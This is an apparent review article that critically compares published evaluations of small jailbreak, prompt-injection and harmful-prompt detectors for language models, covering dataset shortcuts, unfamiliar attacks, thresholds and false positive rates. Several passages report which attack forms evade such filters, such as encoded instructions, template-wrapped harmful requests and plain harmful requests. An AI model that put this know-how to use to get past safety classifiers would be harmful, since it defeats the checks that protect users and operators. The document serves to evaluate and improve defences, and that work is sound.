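Even the 0.833 has some problems. Galinkin and Sablotny also ran a five-part cross-validation, testing on each part of the data after training on the other four, and the Snowflake forest averaged 0.974. Two tests on random parts of the same data should give similar scores, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The paper also lists 15,140 harmless prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues, but that number is the collection's total, including jailbreaks, so some jailbreaks may have been labeled harmless.

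ToxicChat is the only one of the three test sets without an apparent link to the training data. The Snowflake forest missed 74 of its 91 jailbreaks, or 81%. The NVE5 forest missed only 27 but flagged 4.6% of the harmless prompts. Because the set has so few jailbreaks, those false positives lowered its F1 to 0.333. PromptGuard had the highest F1, at 0.529. Galinkin and Sablotny say some of the dataset's jailbreak labels look wrong, but they put the number of actual jailbreaks only slightly below the official count, so bad labels are unlikely to explain most of the misses.

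### Comparisons with larger models

Zheng and colleagues mainly claim that a 67-million-parameter model can match guard models with 7 billion or more. They used AEGIS, a safety dataset in which NVIDIA's annotators labelled about 26,000 prompts and conversations by type of harm. Their classifier got an F1 of 0.89, the same as WildGuard and a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Meta's original Llama Guard scored 0.62, and a version NVIDIA fine-tuned on AEGIS scored 0.85.

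Zheng and colleagues took the scores for these other models from published results, which were based on a different test. NVIDIA's annotators labeled 13% of the dataset "Needs Caution", for prompts that could count as either safe or unsafe. The published evaluation counts those prompts as unsafe, whereas Zheng and colleagues removed them from both their training and test data. Leaving out the ambiguous prompts almost certainly made their test easier.

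They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, and here the differences are much smaller: 0.946 for their model, 0.941 for the fine-tuned Llama Guard and 0.930 for the original. The original Llama Guard ranked the prompts nearly as well, so much of its low F1 must come from its cutoff between safe and unsafe. Meta trained it on a list of six types of harm, while AEGIS has thirteen, so some disagreement about that cutoff is to be expected. The results support the claim that a small classifier can perform about as well as a much larger guard model on the kind of data it trained on, but not that it performs better.

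Galinkin and Sablotny make a similar comparison with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they asked to identify jailbreaks. They report that it missed 17% of jailbreaks and flagged 3% of harmless prompts on their own test set. Those rates would give an F1 of about 0.77, but they report 0.244. The 3% is probably a misprint, because GPT-3.5 flagged 34% and 72% of harmless prompts in the other two tests. Their conclusion that it raised far too many false alarms is therefore probably right, but GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models may do much better.

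### Harmful and harmless prompts from different sources

The highest scores of the four studies belong to Reflex-Guard. At its default threshold, the F1 of its seven classifiers was as follows:

| Classifier | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 0.955 | 0.990 |
| LightGBM | 0.954 | 0.990 |
| Logistic regression | 0.942 | 0.984 |
| XGBoost | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| Random forest | 0.941 | 0.984 |
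| AdaBoost | 0.927 | 0.977 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 0.908 | 0.969 |

Ahmed and colleagues describe a fairly demanding test. All the harmful training prompts came from Anthropic's red-team dataset, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. The 2,568 harmful test prompts came from three other collections, while the 2,000 harmless ones came from the same source as the harmless training prompts.

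The published scores don't match that description. For each of the seven classifiers, the accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 51% of the test prompts were harmful. That is the share in the whole dataset, but the share in the test Ahmed and colleagues describe would be 56%. They also write that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.03. If that were true of the test that produced the published scores, the best classifier's precision at a threshold of 0.25 would be 100%, but they report 95.2%. The scores most likely come from a random split of all the data, which put prompts from every collection in both the training and the test set.

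A random split would also have made the test easier because most of the reworded prompts in the test set would have had other versions of the same prompt in the training data. To get enough examples, Ahmed and colleagues turned 100 harmful prompts from one collection into 800 by replacing words and translating back and forth, and paraphrased 315 Bengali prompts to get another 800. The Bengali prompts are also easy to flag by language alone, because all of them are harmful and the harmless prompts are apparently all in English.

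The larger problem is that the harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources in every split Ahmed and colleagues used, so a classifier can do well by recognising the source, as in the content safety test by Sawtell and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues say their 15,000 harmless prompts come from AlpacaEval, a set of test questions for chatbots, but EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, the documentation for a testing tool, lists only 805 prompts in it. Either each prompt appears about 19 times, or the prompts come from somewhere else. They may come from the similarly named dataset described in Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), which contains 52,000 instructions written by an OpenAI model. In that case, the classifiers may partly have learned to tell a language model's tidy instructions from messages that people typed. Neves and colleagues cite work by Fomin in which such shortcuts affected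 AUC by up to 8.4 points.

A classifier can also score well on familiar data with a simple representation of the prompt. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tested a LightGBM classifier on a random split of nine public sources, and its F1 was within one percentage point of a fine-tuned Gemma 2B's. The classifier used only the frequencies of words or short strings of characters, plus eight simple features such as prompt length, so it had no information about which words have similar meanings. Since these features were enough to nearly match a language model, Reflex-Guard's 0.955 with embeddings is weak evidence that its classifier recognises harmful intent.

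The choice of dataset can affect accuracy more than any part of the classifier's design. Qiu and Li trained and tested the same kind of classifier separately on three datasets, using fine-tuned embeddings. Accuracy was 94.4% on WildGuardMix and 95.5% on WildJailbreak but only 82.2% on BeaverTails. Adding features that describe the structure of the prompt never improved accuracy by more than 0.3 points. A development version of *GuardNet* also did worse on BeaverTails, scoring about 0.65 against about 0.95 on other sources. Neves and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in detecting harmful content. Many jailbreaks have a recognisable style, with long instructions and invented personas, while a plainly worded harmful question gives a small classifier far fewer cues.

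### Which encoder to use

The studies give little reason to choose a large general-purpose encoder. Galinkin and Sablotny tested four encoders, and the best classifier for each got an F1 score between 0.824 and 0.833 on their held-out test. NV-Embed, which is built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, came last by a tiny margin. Ayub and Majumdar found that MiniLM (384 numbers per embedding) did as well as GTE-large (1,024), and that OpenAI's encoder (1,536) did somewhat better than both. They suggest that OpenAI's longer embeddings may be the reason, but the tie between MiniLM and GTE-large counts against that.

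The maximum prompt length made little difference in these tests. The jailbreaks collected by Shen and colleagues average 555 tokens, so an encoder with a limit of 512 cuts off the end of many of them. Two of Galinkin and Sablotny's encoders have that limit. Snowflake's encoder accepts 8,192 tokens, but its F1 was less than 0.01 higher than theirs, apparently because the beginning of these jailbreaks was enough to identify them.

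There is more disagreement about whether to fine-tune the encoder. Galinkin and Sablotny suggest leaving a general-purpose encoder unchanged and training only the classifier, because their forests beat three detectors whose developers had fine-tuned the whole model. But those developers had used different training data, and two of the three test sets gave the forests an advantage. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) compares the approaches more directly on known jailbreaks. A BERT model (a widely used small language model) that learned the representation and the classification together clearly outperformed every combination of a separate representation and classifier. This result and the gains that Zheng and colleagues and Qiu and Li got from fine-tuning their encoders suggest that fine-tuning helps on familiar prompts. However, updates then take more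 computation because the developer has to retrain the encoder as well, and Galinkin and Sablotny count retraining with little computation among the advantages of their approach.

### Whether a flat boundary is enough

The flat boundary of logistic regression cost almost nothing in Reflex-Guard's tests, with an F1 of 0.942 against 0.955 for the best classifier, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompts are already well separated in the embeddings. Ayub and Majumdar came to the opposite conclusion. The same calculation that gave 56% for their best forest gives these shares of malicious prompts caught by each combination:

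| Encoder | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 32% | 51% | 56% |
| GTE-large | 26% | 43% | 50% |
| MiniLM | 25% | 42% | 50% |

With OpenAI's embeddings, logistic regression and the random forest both wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless prompts, but the forest caught far more of the malicious ones. A badly chosen threshold therefore doesn't seem to explain logistic regression's weaker result.

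Ayub and Majumdar also argue from two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, which showed no clear separation between the classes. This evidence is weaker because two classes can overlap completely in such a plot and still be separable by a flat boundary in the full 1,536 dimensions. In the plots made with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, the two dimensions contain only about a quarter of the variation.

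The difference between the two studies probably comes from their data. Reflex-Guard's harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, which may differ throughout in style and subject, and a flat boundary can separate them by those differences. Nearly all the prompts in Ayub and Majumdar's data come from one collection, so the classifier has to find smaller differences between them. Their training set also had about 374,000 prompts, enough for a forest to learn many small regions of harmful prompts.

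In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, which used fine-tuned embeddings, the choice of classifier made little difference. Their best neural network reached 88.8% accuracy and their best reported support vector machine reached 88.3%, a gap of about five prompts. Fine-tuning had already moved the embeddings of safe and unsafe prompts apart, which may have made them easier for either classifier to separate. Zheng and colleagues also seem to have chosen their final settings by comparing results on the test prompts, so a gap that small may be chance.

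Nearest-neighbour lookup can draw the most irregular boundary of the classifiers, but it did worst in both studies that tried it. In Reflex-Guard, it had the highest precision of the seven classifiers (0.963) but missed 14% of harmful prompts. In Galinkin and Sablotny's study, its best F1 was 0.793, compared with 0.824 for the weakest trained classifier. It probably did worse because it has no way to exclude the parts of an embedding unrelated to harm.

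Part of the random forest's advantage in Ayub and Majumdar's study could come from memorisation. They removed duplicates, but a collection of attacks can contain many versions of the same prompt that differ by a few words, and a random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data. A forest can recognise these near-copies by learning a small region of the embedding space around each one. Keeping all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split would show how much of the advantage remains.

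## Detection results on unfamiliar prompts

Testing on a random split overstates how well a classifier detects attacks in unfamiliar prompts, even when the data contain no near-copies, because every collection and type of attack in the test set also appears in the training set. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to prompts like those in these collections.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built 5,441 prompts from templates, about half of them containing injections, and fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, to tell the two kinds apart. The model made no mistakes on a random tenth of these prompts held back for testing, but 70% of the test prompts started with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. On 1,229 other prompts, where 60% of the attacks belonged to three types missing from the training data, accuracy fell to 75.5%, not far above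 the 66.0% that comes from calling every prompt malicious.

The loss varied widely by attack type. The model still caught 88% of attacks that split an instruction into pieces, one of the missing types, but only 18% of encoded instructions. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* describes a similar pattern for a BERT classifier tested on one missing type of jailbreak at a time. The largest drop was for appeals to ethics, the type least like the others in meaning.

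A detector can also lose almost no accuracy in this kind of test. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions caught 99.98% of attacks from families missing from its training data, with no false alarms. But those attacks all have the same narrow aim. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so only the attacks were unfamiliar.

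### Leaving out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing is stricter, because it keeps everything from a source out of training, including any harmless prompts. With K datasets, D₁ to D_K, the developer trains K classifiers, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each classifier on the dataset it missed. The result for dataset Dᵢ is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy. The method is common in other areas of machine learning.

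In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied it to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin's classifiers are activation probes, which use a language model's own activations instead of embeddings from a separate encoder. The main results come from logistic regression on the 4,096 activations that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B computes in its final layer for the last token of the user's message.

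In ordinary five-part cross-validation on the mixed prompts, the probe had an AUC of 0.996. With whole datasets left out, the AUC was 0.912. The chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random harmful one was therefore 8.8% instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as high. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other language models:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
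|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The four models look equally good under cross-validation, so a developer who relied on it could not tell that the probes on the two Qwen models transfer much worse.

Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated the AUC. Eleven of the 17 datasets (18 before Fomin merged two) contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so they have no AUC of their own. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets, but those scores come from different classifiers and may not be on the same scale. But the probe also did worse within single datasets. On the six with an official test set, its accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the rest of the dataset was left out of training.

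Results for the Llama probe varied widely from one left-out dataset to another:

| Left-out dataset | Contents | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections hidden in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 99.6% |
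| Enron | Harmless business emails | 82.6% |

The probe wrongly flagged 17% of the Enron emails, probably because most of the emails left in its training data contained injections. AdvBench and HarmBench contain similar requests, yet the probe's detection rate on one was more than twice its rate on the other. When Fomin left both out of training at once, their combined detection rate fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so the probe needed at least some plain harmful requests in training to detect others. Good results on one model don't necessarily carry over to another. A probe on the smallest Qwen model missed every InjecAgent attack, while the Llama probe detected almost all of them.

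The best threshold also varied by dataset, from 0.01 to 0.73. An operator who picks a threshold on familiar prompts can therefore lose recall on new ones, even if the classifier still ranks them fairly well.

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with two of Meta's guard models at equal false positive rates. When both flagged 3% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 60% of injections hidden in outside text and Llama Guard 3 caught 27%, but Llama Guard 3 caught 97% of plain harmful requests and the probe caught 64%. When the probe and Prompt Guard 2 both flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of the hidden injections and the probe caught 21%. The Prompt Guard 2 result contradicts Fomin's claim, in the summary, that the probe catches more of these attacks than either guard model at equal false positive rates.

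All of these tests use fixed collections of attacks, and attackers who adapt to a known filter do better than fixed tests suggest.

### Recognising the source instead of the attack

One explanation for the gap is that the probes partly learn which dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time with the raw activations that the main probe uses, and 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a very long list of mostly zero numbers, each ideally standing for one concept. Guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time. Since most of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, a classifier that can identify the dataset can usually label the prompt correctly too.

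To find features that work as shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset is missing. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the weight after training on all the datasets and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight without dataset i. If a feature's weight drops from 2 to 0.5 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.25, and most of its apparent value depended on that dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The cutoff of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 56%.

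These shortcuts don't fully explain the gap. When Fomin removed the ones found on Llama, the average AUC changed by only 0.1 points, presumably because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, and none of them came close to closing it:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets (percentage points) |
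|---|---|
| Training against a second network that names the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Removing shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second remedy, which removed the directions that identify the dataset from the activations, is the most informative failure. Detection rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by just 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also contain information about harm, and a developer can't delete the first kind of information without losing some of the second.

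### Word counts and embeddings on new sources

Operators who rent the target model can still use probes like Fomin's by running a smaller open-weight model alongside it and reading that model's activations. A classifier that needs no language model takes less compute. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tests some of the classifiers that need the least compute, which use word counts instead of embeddings.

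The paper combines nine public sources into 43,523 prompts, 55% of them harmful, and uses three conditions. The familiar condition is the random split described earlier. For new sources, the researchers trained on four of the nine and tested on the other five. For disguised text, they took the familiar prompts and replaced letters with similar-looking digits, added typing errors and inserted invisible characters. The F1 scores were as follows:

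| Classifier | Familiar | New sources | Disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 0.939 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |
| Mamba-130M, fine-tuned | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| Flagging everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 |

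The word-count classifiers in the first three rows all did well on familiar prompts but fell below 0.43 on prompts from new sources. LightGBM caught only 26% of the harmful prompts from those sources.

Mamba-130M, a small language model designed to process long texts with little compute, wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts from the new sources, while LightGBM flagged about three. Mamba's recall of 97.5% means it correctly flagged about 3,116 of the 3,196 harmful prompts, and its precision of 98.7% then implies about 41 wrong flags. These figures look almost perfect because the test has so few harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.985, higher than any of the classifiers.

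F1 scores from a balanced test would be easier to interpret. With the same error rates and equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Mamba would score about 0.82, LightGBM 0.40, and a filter that flags everything 0.67. Mamba is still clearly the best of the three, but it blocks two in five harmless requests, which is too many for an operator to use it. Its false positive rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, because the 100 harmless prompts come from JailbreakBench, whose harmless prompts cover topics similar to the harmful ones.

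The paper also doesn't establish that the five test sources were new to Mamba. A single trained version produced Mamba's scores in all three conditions, and its training data may have included those sources. This could make a large difference, since Gemma's F1 on the same test rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when the researchers trained it on the mixed collection, which includes them.

The researchers call the failure of the word-count classifiers confident miscalibration. An operator can send a prompt with an uncertain score, such as 0.45, to a stronger check, but a harmful prompt with a score of 0.05 looks clearly safe. The researchers report that in a test with LightGBM, 72% of the new attacks got a confident harmless verdict. That figure is too high because it counts all the attacks that LightGBM missed (2,307 of 3,196), including those it was unsure about. When the researchers passed LightGBM's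 doubtful cases on to Mamba, Mamba caught 397 of the missed attacks, so at most 1,910 attacks, or 60%, got a confident harmless verdict. That may still be more than four-fifths of the attacks that LightGBM missed.

The researchers attribute this to the word-count classifier giving almost no weight to words missing from its training data. A difference in the kind of prompt may also have contributed. Several of the test sources, including AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of plain harmful requests, while the training sources contain many elaborate jailbreaks. Plain requests have few of the features that a classifier learns to detect from elaborate jailbreaks.

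On disguised text, the word-count classifiers beat Gemma and DeBERTa by more than 20 points, but they had probably been trained on disguised prompts. Elsewhere in the paper, a LightGBM classifier apparently trained only on clean text scored 0.35 on the disguised prompts rather than 0.95. The result therefore suggests that word counts can handle a disguise the developer has anticipated, but it isn't good evidence that they resist disguises in general.

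Embeddings should work better than word counts on prompts with new wording. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, using logistic regression on embeddings from bge-small-en-v1.5, the encoder in Reflex-Guard. They trained on 694 prompts from three collections. For the test on new sources, they used harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca.

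| Classifier | AUC, familiar | AUC, new sources | Recall at 5% false positives, familiar | Recall at 5% false positives, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.896 | 0.673 | 62% | 28% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.933 | 0.828 | 71% | 41% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.982 | 0.868 | 96% | 58% |

Embeddings cut the loss of AUC on unfamiliar prompts roughly in half, from 22 points to 11. RoBERTa, a small language model that Akinrele and Gowda fine-tuned on the same prompts, lost about as much as the embedding classifier but started from a higher level. But the embedding classifier still missed 59% of the new harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% at a rate of 1%. Akinrele and Gowda used the test results to set the thresholds for these figures, whereas a real operator has to set the threshold before any unfamiliar prompts arrive.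 They trained on only 694 prompts, compared with 26,000 for Reflex-Guard, and a larger and more varied training set might transfer better.

Embeddings may not outperform word counts on every kind of new prompt. In another test, Akinrele and Gowda mixed injections with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore". The classifier with the best F1 used only word counts. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that the injections in that test contained especially distinctive words. On a third set, with more ordinary injections and harmless prompts, the embedding classifier with added hand-written rules caught only 24% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

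### Varied data or a larger model

Neves and colleagues argue, based on successive versions of GuardNet, that the variety of attacks in the training data matters more than the size of the model. The first version had an F1 of 0.46 on a collection left out of training. Adding datasets with more languages and more kinds of attack raised it to 0.87 without any change to the network. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, added only about 0.05, and longer training of a later version added 0.02. F1 fell by about 0.16 when a licence check forced the team to drop some datasets.

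The results for the finished system are weaker than they look. Its best-known score, an F1 of 0.92, comes from 50 prompts that a language model wrote for the team, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that some may repeat publicly known attacks. They also picked the threshold that scored highest on those same 50 prompts, although they warn against tuning the threshold on test data. F1 was 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65.

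GuardNet had an F1 of 0.714 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts it had not been trained on, while flagging every prompt would have scored 0.667. It caught 85% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. These results are for a threshold of 0.80, which gave the best F1 of a range of thresholds tested. At 0.65, the threshold the team had chosen earlier, F1 can't have been higher, and GuardNet must have flagged at least as many harmless prompts.

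Two general-purpose language models did better than GuardNet on the same 200 prompts without any special training. Mistral 7B had an F1 score of 0.828 and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.807. Llama's reported recall of 91% and false positive rate of 8% would give an F1 of about 0.91, however, so at least one of its figures is wrong. Both models have more than 150 times as many parameters as GuardNet. But Qwen 2.5 7B, which is about as large, scored only 0.428, so size alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

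Akhi tested Neves and colleagues' claim more directly than they did, by training three sizes of DeBERTa-v3 on the same data, and found no consistent gain from the larger models on unfamiliar attacks. Using all the training prompts instead of a quarter of them didn't help either. However, results for the two smaller models varied by 10 points or more between training runs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Akinrele and Gowda's comparison suggests that the representation also matters, since RoBERTa and the embeddings both transferred better than word counts after training on the same prompts.

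Some failures on new data seem to have less to do with variety or size than with what the detector was built to catch. A detector from the company ProtectAI classified all 50 of GuardNet's in-house prompts correctly but caught none of the harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues see this as a sign that it had memorised public attacks. A simpler explanation is that ProtectAI built it to detect prompt injections, while the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are mostly plain requests for harmful content. Fomin likewise found that it caught 74% of jailbreaks but none of the plain harmful requests. It also had the highest accuracy on Akhi's test of unfamiliar prompts, 93.6%, well ahead of the model Akhi trained. An operator who wants to block both jailbreaks and plain harmful requests needs training data, or a separate classifier, for each.

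The deepset detector from the 2024 comparisons fails in the opposite way, by flagging too many harmless prompts outside its own dataset. On deepset's own test set, it caught 98% of injections and raised no false alarms. On Akhi's prompts, it caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. This agrees with Galinkin and Sablotny's result, so Ayub and Majumdar were probably the ones who read the detector's labels backwards.

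When the training data lacks a type of attack, adding a few examples can improve accuracy substantially. Akhi added 24 examples of encoded and split instructions, and accuracy on a test of those attacks and harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding more examples did not improve accuracy further. The improvement also held for attacks built from templates that didn't appear among the 24.

But all 24 examples were malicious, and the model apparently learned to treat the form itself as a sign of an attack. In a test with other encodings, the share of malicious prompts it caught rose from 23% to 96%, while the share of harmless encoded prompts it let through fell from 92% to 9%. A developer who adds a new kind of attack to the training data should therefore add harmless prompts in the same form.

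## Choosing the threshold and counting wrongly blocked requests

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts.

### Setting the threshold on separate data

Operators often start from a false positive budget, the share of harmless prompts they are willing to block. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the threshold as

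τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C}),

where C is a set of harmless prompts, s(x) is the score of prompt x, α is the budget, and Q₁₋α is the score that only a share α of the prompts exceed. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, the operator sorts the scores and sets the threshold so that only the top ten exceed it.

The prompts in C should not come from the training data. A classifier tends to give unusually low scores to harmless prompts it has trained on, so the threshold would be too low for new prompts. The prompts should not come from the final test either, or the test result becomes the best of several tries, as it did when Neves and colleagues tuned GuardNet's threshold on its 50 test prompts. C also has to be fairly large, because with 200 prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores.

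The source of the harmless prompts also affects how many requests are wrongly blocked. Tehabsim and colleagues trained logistic regression on the hidden states of four open chat models and set thresholds to flag at most 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy written instructions. The same thresholds flagged 12% to 26% of prompts from real chatbot users, partly because the harmless training prompts also included some from Dolly, so the classifiers had been fitted to that style.

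When the researchers set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead, the false positive rate returned to 5% or less, but average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%, depending on the model. When they limited the false positive rate to 1%, average recall was only 19–42%, even though the classifiers had average AUCs of 0.88–0.95.

### Wrong blocks when attacks are rare

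A 5% limit on wrongly blocked harmless prompts still allows many wrong blocks, because nearly all prompts on most services are harmless. The table applies published error rates to a hypothetical service that receives one million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful. The last two rows are both for the random forest on Snowflake embeddings.

| Classifier and test | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Precision |
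|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex-Guard, logistic regression | 94.7% | 5.4% | 947 | 53,900 | 1.7% |
| Galinkin and Sablotny, own test set | 78.1% | 0.92% | 781 | 9,200 | 7.8% |
| Galinkin and Sablotny, ToxicChat | 18.7% | 0.24% | 187 | 2,400 | 7.2% |

Reflex-Guard would block about 57 harmless prompts for every attack it caught. Someone who sent 20 harmless prompts a day would get blocked about once a day. The real figures may be somewhat worse, because the precision Ahmed and colleagues report for this classifier implies a false positive rate of 6.7%, not 5.4%.

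For a harmful share π, recall r and false positive rate f, the precision is

πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f).

If 1% of prompts were harmful instead of 0.1%, Reflex-Guard's precision would rise to 15%. At 0.1%, its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.095%, 1/57 of the reported rate, for half of its blocks to be correct. At that rate, a test with 2,000 harmless prompts would produce about two false alarms, too few to measure the rate reliably.

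The same arithmetic is a problem for Ahmed and colleagues' rule of choosing the threshold with the highest F1. On their data, where about half the prompts are harmful, logistic regression has an F1 of 0.942. On the million prompts, its F1 would be about 0.03, and a much higher threshold would probably be better.

Precision also depends on which harmless prompts the service receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless cases but 3.9% against ones chosen to be difficult. On the original mix of the two, it was 7.6% and would drop to 0.4% if only 0.1% of cases were attacks.

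Much lower rates are possible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a multi-stage system at Anthropic flagged 0.05% of production queries, or 500 per million, during a month-long trial. This refusal rate includes any attacks the system caught, so at most 500 queries per million were wrongly flagged. Reflex-Guard would flag about 110 times as many prompts. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic's system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it also checks the model's answers.

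### Reflex-Guard's threshold sweep

Ahmed and colleagues argue that one threshold can't suit every attack. They tested their best classifier, HistGradientBoosting, on 60 prompts that hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template. It caught none of them at the default threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03.

| Threshold | Template attacks caught (of 60) | Other harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
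| 0.03 | 60 | 1.3% |
| 0.04 | 45 | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 35 | 2.4% |
| 0.06 | 20 | 3.0% |
| 0.07 | 0 | 3.5% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 4.1% |

The paper also says that most of the 60 scores fall between 0.019 and 0.023, which is inconsistent with a threshold of 0.03 catching all of them. The stated range is probably wrong, because the sweep implies an average score of about 0.05, which matches the average in the paper.

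More importantly, Ahmed and colleagues report that the highest score among 2,000 harmless test prompts was 0.027, so a threshold of 0.03 would block none of them. But this conflicts with the classifier's published precision, which implies about 124 wrong flags among those prompts even at the higher threshold of 0.25.

If the count of 124 wrong flags is correct, a threshold of 0.03 would block at least 6% of harmless prompts, and probably more. If the maximum of 0.027 is correct, the sweep must have used much easier harmless prompts than the main test, possibly ones with copies in the training data. Even zero wrong flags in 2,000 prompts would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.15%, or 1,500 wrong blocks per million harmless prompts.

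Ahmed and colleagues suggest using 0.03 only for prompts that contain phrases typical of these attacks, such as a claim to be doing research. Honest users write such phrases too, so an operator would need harmless prompts that contain them to set the lower threshold properly. The paper doesn't report a test on such prompts. Ahmed and colleagues also based the 0.03 threshold on the same 60 attacks they used to measure how well it works.

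Sudden jumps in detection do happen in other systems. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a detector reading Llama 2's hidden states caught 11% of one kind of jailbreak at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Attacks built from one template can get nearly identical scores, so a small change in the threshold can catch or miss all of them together. The extra detection came with about 22,000 more wrong blocks per million harmless prompts. There is a reasonable case for attack-specific thresholds, but Reflex-Guard's sweep doesn't show that they improve detection without adding wrong blocks.

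### Whether a score of 0.8 means 80%

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of harm, so that 80% of the prompts with a score of 0.8 are harmful. An operator with calibrated scores could work out the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. If a missed attack costs m and a wrong block costs b, blocking a prompt with harm probability p is worthwhile when pm is at least (1 − p)b, which gives a threshold of

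b ÷ (b + m).

A threshold of 0.25 would mean that a missed attack is three times as bad as a wrong block.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) defines it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b of the N predictions are in bin b. A version for harm scores compares the average score in each bin with the share of harmful prompts. Suppose 60 prompts score about 0.1 and 20% of them are harmful, while 40 prompts score about 0.8 and 60% are harmful. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14.

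Temperature scaling corrects scores by dividing the raw score z by a constant T before the sigmoid function. With T at 6, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.68. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), fitted values of T between 5.7 and 8.1 reduced the calibration error of four language models used as moderators from 0.125–0.198 to 0.035–0.051 on held-out data. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't make a classifier better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

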